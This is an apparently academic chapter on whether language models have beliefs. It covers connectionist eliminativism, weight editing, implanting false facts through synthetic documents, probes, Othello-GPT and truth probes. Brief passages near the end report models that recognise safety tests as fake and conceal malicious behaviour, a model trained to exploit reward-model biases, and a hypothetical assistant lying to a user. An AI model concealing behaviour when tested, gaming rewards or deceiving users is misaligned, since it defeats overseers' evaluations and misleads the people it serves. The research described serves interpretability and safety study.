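In the museum case, they would need to find the state that made the assistant mention Mondays and replace only the part that stands for Monday with the part that stands for Tuesday. The assistant should then write that the museum is closed on Tuesdays, move Marta's visit to another day and stop warning her about meeting her friend in the café on Monday. A reductionist would then have good reason to say the assistant had believed the museum was closed on Mondays, but not if only the statement changed and the visit stayed on Tuesday.

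## Whether a network stores its beliefs separately

Researchers could replace Monday with Tuesday in the assistant's state only if they could change one fact in the network without disturbing the others. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that some networks don't allow this, because they store everything they have learned in the same connections. They concluded that if human memory works this way, people have no beliefs.

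They did not claim that human memory works this way, and they expected some readers to reverse the argument. Anyone certain that people have beliefs, as Fodor was, can treat the argument as a reason to reject these networks as models of the mind. Churchland and Stich had already criticised folk psychology on other grounds, but this argument depends mainly on folk psychology's picture of memory.

### Propositional modularity

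Propositional modularity is the claim that beliefs and similar states are functionally discrete, have content, and cause behaviour and other mental states. A state is functionally discrete if it can appear, disappear and have effects independently of others. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. He couldn't have had that belief without knowing something about cars and refrigerators, but given that knowledge, it seems natural that he could gain or lose this one belief.

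The claim needs all three parts, because a state can have any two of these features and still not be what we ordinarily call a belief. A single connection in a network is discrete and has effects, but it need not mean anything. The sentences on Stich's inner screen are discrete and meaningful, but they have no effects if a surgeon can remove them without changing what the person thinks or does. A whole network may carry the information that dogs have fur and answer questions correctly because of it. The network then has content and effects, but no discrete state that is its belief about dogs.

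The need for separate states is clearest when someone has two beliefs that could each lead to the same action. Alice wants to send some e-mails and believes she can do so from her office. She also wants to talk to her research assistant and believes he is there. According to folk psychology, when she goes to the office, there is a fact about why she went. She may have gone only to see her assistant, in which case her belief about e-mail played no part in her going, although she still had it. If he had been away, she might have gone because of that belief instead.

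Ramsey and colleagues give a similar example about inference. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. He concludes that the butler is lying, and we assume that one or both of these beliefs led him to that conclusion.

This makes sense only if the belief about the hotel can be active while the belief about the train is idle. Older models of memory allowed for this. In the semantic networks of the psychologists Collins and Quillian, each proposition has its own node, linked to nodes for the concepts it contains. A researcher can delete one proposition and leave the others, or check whether a search of the network reached a particular one.

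### Two small networks

The networks that Ramsey and colleagues had in mind spread the information about each proposition over many connections, and none of the hidden units between input and output stands for anything in particular. The argument also applies only if psychologists offer such a network as a theory of memory, rather than as an account of the hardware on which some other theory runs.

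To illustrate, they built Network A, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They wrote each proposition as 16 digits, eight for the animal and eight for the property, so that "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. A training program adjusted the connections until the output was above 0.9 for ten true propositions and below 0.1 for six false ones, such as "Fish have legs". The network then correctly classified two propositions it had not been trained on, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

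No part of Network A stores only the information that dogs have fur. The codes for dogs, cats and fish all begin with 11, so the connections from the first two input units take part in every judgement. We can't ask whether the network used what it had learned about cats' paws when it judged that dogs have fur, because no part of it stores only the information that cats have paws.

Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same 16 propositions plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, adding this proposition would have meant adding one node. Here, the two networks differed in many places, and no group of differences corresponded to the proposition about eggs. But some of the differences may have been accidental. Training usually starts from random weights, so even two networks trained on the same propositions can end up with very different connections. A better test would be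 to change one fact in a trained network.

Ramsey and colleagues also pointed out that endlessly many networks could store the information that dogs have fur while having nothing in common that we could describe in terms of units and connections. Folk psychology treats the people who believe that dogs have fur as a group we can generalise about, but these networks don't form such a group at the level of connections. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that nothing in such networks is similar enough to a belief to count as one. They thought beliefs would turn out to be more like caloric, which scientists decided had never existed, than like the planets, which people still accepted as real after Copernicus showed that earlier astronomers were wrong about them.

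### Activations and dispositions

One objection is that a network might store its beliefs separately in a way that is hard to see. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knew the system could erase that sentence and no other. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that finding such a hidden code in their networks would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought their critics had to show that one was likely.

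Other critics suggested that a belief might be a pattern of activation, such as the levels of 21, 75, 73 and 12 in Network A's hidden units when it judges "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues replied that such a pattern lasts only while the network is processing that proposition, whereas most of us have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials while rarely thinking about it. They also argued that the belief could not be a standing disposition to produce the pattern, like a sugar cube's disposition to dissolve. The same connections produce all of the network's patterns, so one disposition could not be active in Clouseau's inference while another was idle.

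The reply about activations is less convincing for language models, because a transformer has a vector for every word at every layer, while Network A has only one pattern at a time. The binding experiments showed that a language model can keep facts from a conversation separate while using them.

This also suggests an answer to the question about Clouseau. If the hotel's closure showed up in the activations that led to his conclusion but the train's cancellation did not, we could say that only the belief about the hotel was active. Chalmers places occurrent attitudes in the activations and standing ones in the weights. On that division, the argument would then be a problem only for standing beliefs.

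### Whether folk psychology says anything about storage

The philosopher Frances Egan replied in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that folk psychology includes no claim about how the brain stores beliefs. She accepts that beliefs, as folk psychology describes them, are discrete inner causes, but denies that they must correspond to discrete parts of a network. Ramsey and colleagues inferred that if no separate part of a network represents a proposition, the representation of that proposition can't cause anything. This doesn't follow if a state spread across the network can be a cause, and they gave no argument that it can't.

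Egan compares beliefs with the gene for sickle-cell anaemia to show that a cause can be distinct in one science without matching anything a lower-level science would pick out. Geneticists can say that the gene causes the disease even if the chemical structures that make it up have no special importance in biochemistry. The example is not ideal, because biochemists traced the disease to a single change in haemoglobin in the 1950s, but her point doesn't depend on it.

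Her evidence that folk psychology includes no assumptions about how beliefs are stored comes partly from children. By the age of about six, they are good at attributing beliefs, and nothing suggests that they have any view about how the brain stores them. Adults also agree on what other people believe, even though they have very different ideas about what beliefs are made of. Discovering that memory is distributed would not refute folk psychology. It could still turn out to be false, for example if Martians were moving our bodies by remote control, because our actions would then not result from our own beliefs.

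Egan adds that nobody loses exactly one belief. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he can't receive calls. So folk psychology can require only that beliefs be roughly separable.

Her reply leaves unexplained the difference that folk psychology draws between Alice going to the office because of the e-mail, because of her assistant and because of both. If nothing inside Alice differed between these cases, it would be hard to see what made one description true. Even if the difference is complicated and spread across the brain, it should be possible in principle to change one of her beliefs, leave the other alone and see what she does. Egan mentions a very simple network by Forster and Saidel that allows this, even though it stores its representations in distributed form.

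### Editing a single fact

Language models allow the same test on a much larger scale because they store a great many facts in shared weights. Nobody designed them as models of human memory, so they can't show whether people have beliefs. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to look for particular facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

1. Give the model an unfinished sentence, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and record its activations as it answers "Seattle".
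2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that it no longer gives that answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring one of the original activations, and see which ones bring "Seattle" back.

Restoring activations near the end of the sentence worked, as expected, since the answer comes next. Restoring them in the middle layers at the end of the subject's name also worked. Meng and colleagues concluded that components in those layers retrieve what the model has learned about the subject.

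They then treated the weights of one such component as a table that pairs keys with values. The key is a vector for the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and the value is a vector that carries the fact, such as its being in Paris. To move the tower to Rome, they changed the weights so that the same key produced a new value. In its simplest form, the change is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k),

where W is the table of weights, k is the key and v is the new value. Wk is the value that the weights produce now, so the added term supplies the difference. Their own formula also takes other keys into account in order to disturb them less.

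Suppose the table has two rows, (1, 1) and (1, −1). To get a value, we multiply each row by the key, number by number, and add up the results. Let (2, 0) stand for Paris and (0, 2) for Rome. Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome changes the rows to (0, 0) and (2, 0), with these effects:

| Subject | Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 1) | (2, 0), Paris | (0, 2), Rome |
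| Colosseum | (1, −1) | (0, 2), Rome | (0, 2), Rome |
| Louvre | (1, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5), closer to Paris | (0, 2), Rome |

All four weights help store each of these facts, and the edit changes all four. The network's location for the Colosseum stays the same because its key doesn't overlap with the Eiffel Tower's. The Louvre's key does overlap, so the network now wrongly places the Louvre in Rome. Two facts can therefore share all their weights and still be separable, and the less their keys overlap, the more separable they are. Ramsey and colleagues were right that no weight in such a network belongs to a single fact, but that doesn't rule out changing one fact alone.

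In GPT-2 XL, the edits carried over to rewordings of the question and to longer passages about the subject, and mostly left other subjects alone, but they worked in only one direction. Meng and colleagues noted that the model stores "The Space Needle is Seattle's iconic landmark" separately from "Seattle's iconic landmark is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. Each edit therefore changed something smaller than a belief, because someone who came to believe that the Space Needle was in another city would normally stop naming it when asked about Seattle's landmarks. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing gave almost no guidance about which layer to edit, so a successful edit doesn't show that the model had stored the fact in the edited layer.

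### Implanting a belief with its consequences

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply a false fact can take hold in Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model. They used 24 false facts, each with a detailed supporting story, and compared three ways of implanting them: putting the fact in the prompt, editing the weights with a newer method called AlphaEdit, and training the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that took the fact for granted, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

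One of the false facts was that cakes bake best at 450°F, when recipes normally call for 350°F. Without mentioning it, the researchers asked for code to control a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget (hotter ovens might wear out sooner).

AlphaEdit did poorly. It often implanted one aspect of a story without the others, and adding many rewordings of each edit didn't help. Prompting affected the model's answers to all three kinds of request, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged. Models trained on the documents usually applied the fact in new tasks and defended it in debate. A version of Qwen3-32B trained this way acknowledged that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F. Allowing it up to 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) to reconsider made almost no difference.

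This took far more than one edit. The documents contained about 20 million tokens in total, and the false belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Using more varied documents made little difference to how the model answered direct questions but greatly improved its grasp of the belief's consequences. The change to the weights could still be simple. Slocum and colleagues obtained strong results when they restricted each change to one vector multiplied by another, as in the Eiffel Tower example, though this took ten passes through the documents instead of one.

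Training implanted some false facts more successfully than others. The probability a model assigned to the false answer before training accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in success on most measures. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Implanted facts also affected answers to unrelated questions. One model was trained on synthetic documents saying that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had done well in trials. It then mentioned the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Mixing web pages into the training data and starting each synthetic document with a special marker made such irrelevant mentions rarer but did not eliminate them.

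Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that models trained on documents about a single false fact also became worse at distinguishing real things from fictional ones. They asked models whether 24 real and 24 fictional things were real, then subtracted the average probability of "real" for the fictional things from the average for the real ones. A model that distinguishes them perfectly scores 1. As with Network B, adding one proposition affected much more than that proposition.

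Sutradhar and Roger also tried to make a model accept any fact placed in a labelled part of its prompt. They trained it on documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact before each document, and then tested it on new false facts. On simple questions, the original model acted on the new fact 9 per cent of the time without citing the prompt. This rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. The trained model also kept most of its ability to tell real things from fictional ones.

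A fact supplied in the prompt is easy to separate from the rest, since deleting it removes its influence. But it is less like a standing belief, because it lasts only as long as the prompt contains it. The model also gave it up when challenged more often than models trained on that fact alone did. Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean only that a model behaves as if it believes.

### What partial separability means for replacement and refinement

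These results weaken the argument for replacement. Ramsey and colleagues' argument depends on networks in which it makes no sense to single out one proposition, but researchers can single out facts in language models, if imperfectly. An eliminativist can reply that the most precise edits changed one-way associations, while the changes that most resembled new beliefs also affected other matters. On this view, a science of such networks should describe associations, and "belief" is a loose name for large collections of them.

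But the most useful generalisations about implanted facts refer to their content. Slocum and colleagues implanted the same six false facts in models from several families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The implanting worked even though the models' weights were very different, and it worked at least as well in larger models as in smaller ones. It also worked better for plausible facts than for implausible ones. Ramsey and colleagues thought we could not generalise in this way about networks that have nothing in common at the level of connections.

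For a refiner, separability is a matter of degree, and a refiner can also use it to grade a machine's beliefs. A state is more separable the less else changes when we change it. The false belief about cakes would do fairly well on integration, but less well on separability if implanting it made the model worse at telling real things from fictional ones. The belief about gravity was active in one kind of task and absent in another, much like the beliefs that people seem to keep in separate stores. People don't lose beliefs strictly one at a time either, so a refiner has no reason to demand perfect separability from a machine.

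Developers could use the same methods to ask Alice's question about Marta's assistant. Suppose it had learned that the museum is closed on Mondays and that the bus there doesn't run on Mondays, and it scheduled her visit for Tuesday. They could edit one or both facts in a copy of the model and ask for the plan again. If the visit moved to Monday only when they changed the museum's hours, the assistant had relied on the hours. If it moved only when they changed both facts, either fact would have been enough to rule out Monday, and they would have to examine the activations to see which one the assistant had used.

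## Whether contents and attitudes can be read from inside a model

To see whether the assistant had relied on the museum's hours or the bus timetable, developers would have to work out what its activations represented while it planned Marta's trip, and whether it took that content to be true. A neutral theorist needs both answers to write a useful thought log. Researchers have fairly good methods for finding the content of a state, but much weaker ones for finding the model's attitude toward it.

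### Tests for information and use

Most theories of content require a state to carry information about something and the system to use that information. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding turned these two conditions into tests in 2023, and Millière and Buckner illustrate the tests with subject-verb agreement. To correctly continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", a language model has to match the verb to "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. The hypothesis is that some pattern of activation represents the subject as singular or plural.

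To test for information, a researcher collects sentences with singular and plural subjects, records the model's activations and trains a probe on them. A common kind of probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h)),

where h is the list of activations after subtracting their average and w is a list of weights that the probe learns. To get w·h, we multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. The answer, p, is the probability that the subject is plural. Suppose w is (1, −1, 0). If a sentence about keys produces the activations (2, 0, 5), then w·h is 2 and p is 0.88. If a sentence about one key produces (0, 2, 5), w·h is −2 and p is 0.12. A probe that also does well on new sentences shows that the activations carry information about number.

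Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures information by how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. If half of all subjects are plural, the uncertainty about a subject's number is 1 bit. A probe that is right 90 per cent of the time, for singular and plural alike, leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so its output carries about 0.53 bits of information. Yetman's information condition requires only that this information be above zero, far less than Dretske demanded. Many states will therefore meet the condition, and the test for use has to exclude most of them.

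To test whether the model uses the information about grammatical number, the researcher changes that information and leaves everything else alone. In the example, (2, 0, 5) becomes (0, 2, 5). The 5, which might encode that keys are made of metal, stays the same. If the model now writes "is", it was relying on the part that changed. In 2022, Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations and found that its verbs agreed with their subjects less often.

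Yetman uses the example of a map of Toronto to explain why it matters how information is used. The map carries information about the city's streets, and also about which ink the printer had in stock. Someone who finds her way with it relies only on the information about the streets, so for her the map represents the streets. He concludes that a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables the system to behave reliably in varied conditions, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. He leaves open whether such a state is a belief.

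### Showing that an error is a misrepresentation

Suppose the model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". It may have represented the subject as plural, or it may have represented it correctly and gone wrong later. Millière and Buckner describe how to find out:

1. Apply the probe to the activations for this sentence. If it classifies the subject as singular, the cause of the error probably lies elsewhere.
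2. If the probe classifies the subject as plural, change that part of the activations to singular and leave the rest alone.
3. Let the model continue. If it now writes "is", there is good evidence that it made the error because it had misrepresented the subject.

The test assumes that the state has the function of tracking the subject. If its function were to track the nearest noun, the state would have been right about "cabinets", and the fault would lie in how the model used it. The same difficulty arose with the frog and the pellet. An intervention can't remove it, so researchers need a theory of function before they can call a state false.

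Harding makes the possibility of misrepresentation a third condition, but Yetman leaves it out because correct representation alone doesn't explain success. Someone who has an accurate map of Toronto but mistakes north for south will get lost every time. The wrong answer Joel got doesn't show that the assistant misrepresented the museum's hours, since it could have represented them correctly and still written something else.

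### Othello-GPT

Grammatical number is a feature of text, but in 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues asked whether a network trained only on sequences of symbols could represent something the symbols were about. They chose Othello, a game in which two players put black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

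Othello-GPT is a transformer trained to predict the next move from transcripts of Othello games. A transcript lists the squares where players put their discs, but not the discs' colours or which discs have changed colour. Nobody gave the network the rules or showed it a board. It nevertheless learned to predict legal moves, which depend on the colours of discs all over the board.

To find out how, the researchers trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the network's activations. The probes worked on new games. Neel Nanda and colleagues later showed that linear probes were enough if the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

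The researchers then changed the board that the activations encoded. Suppose c4 holds a black disc, d4 holds a white one, and e4 is empty. Black may play e4 because that traps the white disc. If we alter the activations so that the probe classifies d4 as black, a network that uses this information should stop predicting e4, unless the move traps discs in another direction. Othello-GPT's predictions changed to match the altered board. The transcript was unchanged, so the new predictions must have come from the edited activations.

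This result made Othello-GPT the standard example of a network with an inner model of a world. Goldstein and Levinstein use it as their case study in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). They argue that if representing something means carrying information about it, nothing in particular prevents language models from representing the world.

Further work in 2024 suggests, according to Millière and Buckner, that Othello-GPT works out the board by combining many local rules, some of which conflict, rather than by following one consistent procedure. For example, one rule might cover only what happens to b4 when someone has just played on a4 and c4 is occupied. Together the rules usually give the right board, but the network may have nothing that corresponds to the general rule about trapping discs. Probes that check each square separately can't reveal this, because many small rules and one general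 rule can produce the same 64 answers.

A neutral theorist can still record that the network represented the square d4 as white, but can't conclude from this that it understood how d4 came to be white or that it was planning ahead. Millière and Buckner say there is no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out future moves to find a way to win.

### Contents in large models

Researchers could test Othello-GPT thoroughly because they knew the correct label for every square. A large language model deals with nearly everything people write about, so nobody can train a probe for each possible content. Some newer methods therefore start from the activations and look for whatever contents the activations encode.

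In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. It had 34 million units and had to reproduce each list of activations using only about a hundred units at a time. Just under half of the units seemed to have a meaning that people could understand, though Claude did the interpreting. One unit was active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge and for pictures of it. When the researchers amplified that unit, the model kept bringing up the bridge.

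Chalmers points out that such units mostly reveal concepts rather than whole contents, and that some may not stand for concepts. For example, one unit was active when the model flattered people, but it may not stand for flattery, since someone can flatter without thinking about it.

In 2024, Feng and colleagues found whole contents by using the tags that bind people to countries. One probe picked out names, another countries, and a third matched the names to the countries. From these the researchers could read off, for example, that Greg lives in Italy. The method works only for relations that the researchers have chosen in advance.

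Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied more recent Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They looked for states that dispose a model to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer they calculated

J = the average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at that layer)

over a thousand texts. J shows how much a small change at that layer usually changes the activations from which the model chooses its words. Multiplying a layer's activations by J, and then by the model's own output weights, gives a score for every word in its vocabulary.

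In one test, the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the high-scoring words included "nine" and, in later layers, "seven", though the model wrote neither. In another test, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and name it. "Soccer" scored highly just before the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

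Most of what a model encodes about a concept seems not to be available for it to report. The researchers split each concept's vector into a part built from a few of these word patterns, which typically accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, and a remainder. Yet swapping the word-pattern part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5 per cent.

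These experiments bear on inferential promiscuity, one of the marks of a language of thought. With the word patterns suppressed, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it did poorly at more complex internal reasoning. A model can also use information for one task without making it more widely available. When asked to continue a story set in the past, the model used the right tense, but "past" was not among the high-scoring words. The word did appear if the model was instead asked when the events took place. A thought log that recorded only that the model represented the tense would not show this difference.

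Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the method finds single words more easily than phrases and captures the model's reportable states only approximately. The method also comes from the company that makes the models. Outside researchers can apply it to open models but cannot repeat the experiments on Claude's activations.

### Four standards for a belief

A model can represent "seven" without believing anything about seven. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) propose looking for a state that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They set four standards that such a state can meet to varying degrees.

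- Accuracy: where we would expect the model to know the answer, it mostly marks true sentences as true and false ones as false.
- Coherence: if it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it marks "Paris is not in France" as false. It also treats "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state works for cities, numbers and any other subject.
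- Use: the model relies on the state, in the way appropriate to belief, when it produces text.

Although people have false beliefs, Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because beliefs should help explain why the model performs so well, and true beliefs do that. They compare this requirement to Davidson's rule against interpretations that attribute massive error. The requirement applies only where both we and the model should know the answer, so researchers can't use it to test for beliefs about free will or economic policy.

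One standard isn't enough. Suppose researchers find a state in Marta's assistant that marks "the museum is closed on Mondays" as true and "the museum is open on Mondays" as false, and that is equally reliable about trains, planets and arithmetic. When they reverse the state, the assistant still gives the same answers, plan and warning about the café. The state is accurate, coherent and uniform, but it fails the standard of use because, like the removable screen in Stich's example, it has no effect on what the assistant does.

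Testing whether a model uses a representation is harder for beliefs than for grammar. If we change "keys" from plural to singular, we know which verb form should follow. But what someone does because of a belief also depends on what they want. An assistant that wants to inform Joel and one that wants to mislead him would both benefit from knowing the museum's hours, but they would tell him different things.

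Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark avoided some of this difficulty in 2023 by asking models directly whether statements were true. By altering the activations that seemed to encode truth, they could make a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This is good evidence that the model used those activations to answer, but it doesn't show that the model uses them in other tasks, such as planning a trip.

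### Truth probes and negation

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that accurately distinguished true sentences from false ones using a model's activations. But their sentences did not include negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would give. Training the probes on other negated sentences did not solve the problem.

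The probes had apparently learned a feature that merely correlated with truth in the original sentences. Negations are easy to add, but other features that correlate with truth are harder to remove, because on any list of settled facts, nearly every true sentence is also easy to check online and believed by most Westerners.

Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid labels. Their method looks for a pattern that gives a sentence and its negation probabilities adding up to about 1, as a coherent believer would. Levinstein and Herrmann also found this method fragile, arguing that too many properties are coherent in this way. For example, the things most Westerners believe are fairly consistent with one another.

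Later studies suggest that probes do not always fail on negations. Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that the failure depended more on the language model than on the probe. They trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, using Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, report that Bao and colleagues found that probes carried over well to simple logical changes but less well to sets of harder questions.

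Poulis and colleagues found that the result also depends on which layer of the network is probed. They trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" at each of the 32 layers of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Each probe's score was the chance that it would rank a random true sentence above a random false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is exactly backwards. By the fourth layer, the probes were nearly perfect on new affirmative sentences. On negated ones, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0. We would expect this if they had learned only whether a city and a country go together, because they would then rate "Paris is not in France" as true. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of sentence.

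So a probe could pass or fail Levinstein and Herrmann's test on the same model, depending on the layer. But probes that passed it still failed on other tasks:

| Training sentences | Test sentences | Layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | The same, negated | 4–10 | about 0 |
| Sums with one operation | Locations of cities, including negated and paired statements | 25 | 0.96 |
| How many of two cities are in a country | How many of five cities are in a country | 25 | 0.57 |
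| How many of five cities are in a country | The same task, new examples | 25 | 0.82 |

A probe trained only on arithmetic could sort statements about cities, which is some evidence of uniformity, but the counting tasks show its limits. A probe trained on counts of five cities scored 0.82, so the model's activations did carry information about whether those counts were correct. A probe trained on counts of two cities found almost none of that information. Transfer from two-step to three-step sums was no better, with a score below 0.65.

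The pattern that separated simple truths from falsehoods also changed with the model's instructions, becoming almost unrelated to the original when Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement. If the assistant represents truth differently when asked to check a claim, a probe trained on statements without that request may fail when developers most want to use it.

The largest model in this study had about 9 billion parameters, so larger models might do better. Poulis and colleagues did not examine what the models wrote, so their results cover accuracy, coherence and uniformity but not use. Other recent work they review has similar results. Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that probes generalised better after training on more than 40 varied datasets. Haller and colleagues found in 2025 that probes became unreliable when the wording of the input was corrupted.

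### Measuring credence

Marking a sentence as true doesn't show how confident the model is. With people, we can offer a reward that makes honesty the best policy. Suppose someone reports a credence of x, and we pay them 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the statement is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If their real credence is p, their expected payment is

p(1 − (1 − x)²) + (1 − p)(1 − x²),

which is highest when x = p. Someone with a credence of 0.75 expects about 81 cents if they report 0.75, but only 75 cents if they claim to be certain. The method assumes that they want the money. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, we can promise a language model payment, but it can't receive any, and we have no reason to think it would care.

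Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street considered three other methods in 2025 and found all of them unreliable. The simplest is to ask the model how confident it is. But the choice of each word in the reply is partly random, so the model may answer "90 per cent" the first time and "70 per cent" the next. The model may also be giving a number it has learned people usually give in such replies, rather than reporting an inner degree of belief.

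Another method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If the assistant says that the museum is closed in 80 of 100 replies, perhaps its credence is 0.8. The difficulty is that this proportion depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the program favours likely words. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the model gives "closed" a probability of 0.8 and "open" 0.2, then:

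| Temperature | Share of replies saying "closed" |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94 per cent |
| 1 | 80 per cent |
| 2 | 67 per cent |

A user can change this setting without giving the model any evidence about museums.

The model's original probabilities avoid the problem of temperature, but they are probabilities of words. Keeling and Street call the step from words to credence a bridging problem. After "The museum is closed on", the model might give "Mondays" a probability of 0.4 and "Monday" 0.2, although both express the same content. It might give "public" 0.3, because many museums close on public holidays. These probabilities don't mean that the model doubts the museum is closed on Mondays. If the sentence comes from a novel, the most likely word may even make it false.

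Probes also produce a number between 0 and 1, but that number depends on the examples used to train the probe. In 2023, Kevin Liu and colleagues found that where models were uncertain, probes were often better calibrated than the models' answers, meaning that statements the probes rated at 0.7 were true closer to 70 per cent of the time. Good calibration makes a probe useful for predicting whether a statement is true, but it doesn't show that the model itself has that degree of belief, because a weather forecaster could be well calibrated about matters on which the model has no view.

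A more promising approach would be to look for a state whose value changes by degrees. Evidence for or against a statement should raise or lower that value, and raising it should make the model take greater risks on the statement being true. If researchers found such a state, they would still have to show that its values behaved like probabilities. For instance, the values for a statement and its negation should add up to 1.

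### What internal evidence shows about attitude

Truth probes are used to detect belief by detecting whether a model marks a statement as true, which makes it hard to separate belief from supposition. Schouten and colleagues reported in 2025 that putting a premise before a statement can change how a probe classifies it. A model given a text about a museum that opens on Mondays may mark "the museum opens on Mondays" as true, whether the text was a notice or a novel. The mark might mean only that the statement is true according to the text.

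Researchers could distinguish these cases by tracing what the state affects. They could give the assistant a story in which the museum opens on Mondays, then ask it to continue the story and to plan a real trip. A supposition should affect only the story. If changing the state also moved the real visit to Monday, the assistant would be treating the content much as a believer does.

Gurnee and colleagues describe activation patterns that may help to identify pretence. When their model played a character other than Claude, the word "fictional" scored highly in its activations. "Fake" and "fictional" also appeared in some safety tests, apparently because the model recognised the scenario as a test. When the researchers removed those patterns, some models behaved maliciously in ways they had previously concealed, so the patterns had affected how the models responded to the rest of the scenario.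 A state that marks a scenario as unreal and changes behaviour accordingly does some of what an attitude does, but a single word doesn't show which contents the state applies to.

Goals are harder to detect because, as Chalmers notes, training a probe requires examples with known labels. We can label sentences as true or false, but usually have no independent list of a model's goals. Researchers can get round this by deliberately giving a model a goal and checking whether a method detects it. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model trained to exploit biases in the system that rated its answers, and found "reward" and "bias" among its high-scoring words. In a model disposed to write malicious code, they found "secretly" and "trick". These words are useful warnings, but they might also score highly in a model asked to look for malicious code. To show that "reward" reflects a goal, researchers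 would need to block the model's usual route to the reward and find that it takes others.

Many models now write out their reasoning before answering, and may mention goals and degrees of confidence. Chalmers warns that this reasoning leaves out much of what happens inside the model and can misstate why it gave an answer, so researchers who use it to identify the model's attitudes need to check it against the activations.

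A model can also have a content in mind while rejecting it. When Gurnee and colleagues told models to ignore a concept, the concept appeared in the models' activations more often than when nobody had mentioned it, but less often than when they told the models to think about it. So if developers found "closed" among the assistant's high-scoring words while it told Joel that the museum was open on Mondays, that alone would not show that it was lying.

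Developers could learn more by removing that state and repeating the conversation. If the assistant still told Joel that the museum was open but no longer steered him towards Tuesday, the state had been guiding its advice even though it had told him the opposite. That would be much stronger evidence of a lie. But the assistant might only have accepted that the museum was closed, without believing it. Developers would need the behavioural tests that Friedman and Duede suggest to rule that out.

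## Whether fitting behaviour is enough for belief

Friedman and Duede proposed behavioural tests to supplement probes of a model. Some philosophers go further and hold that fitting behaviour is enough for belief. On their view, if the assistant reliably talks and plans like something that believes the museum is closed on Mondays, it believes this, whatever its activations are like.

### The intentional stance

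Dennett described three ways to predict what a thing, such as a chess computer, will do. From the physical stance, we would calculate the electric currents in its circuits, which is hopeless in practice. From the design stance, we trace the steps of its program, assuming that it works as its makers intended. From the intentional stance, the only one useful to someone playing against it, we assume that it wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a good move.

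Dennett thought that anything whose behaviour we can predict well by attributing beliefs and desires to it has beliefs. This is a form of interpretationism. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They judge such a hypothesis by its accuracy, its power (whether it makes predictions in many different circumstances) and its tractability (whether the predictions are easy to work out).

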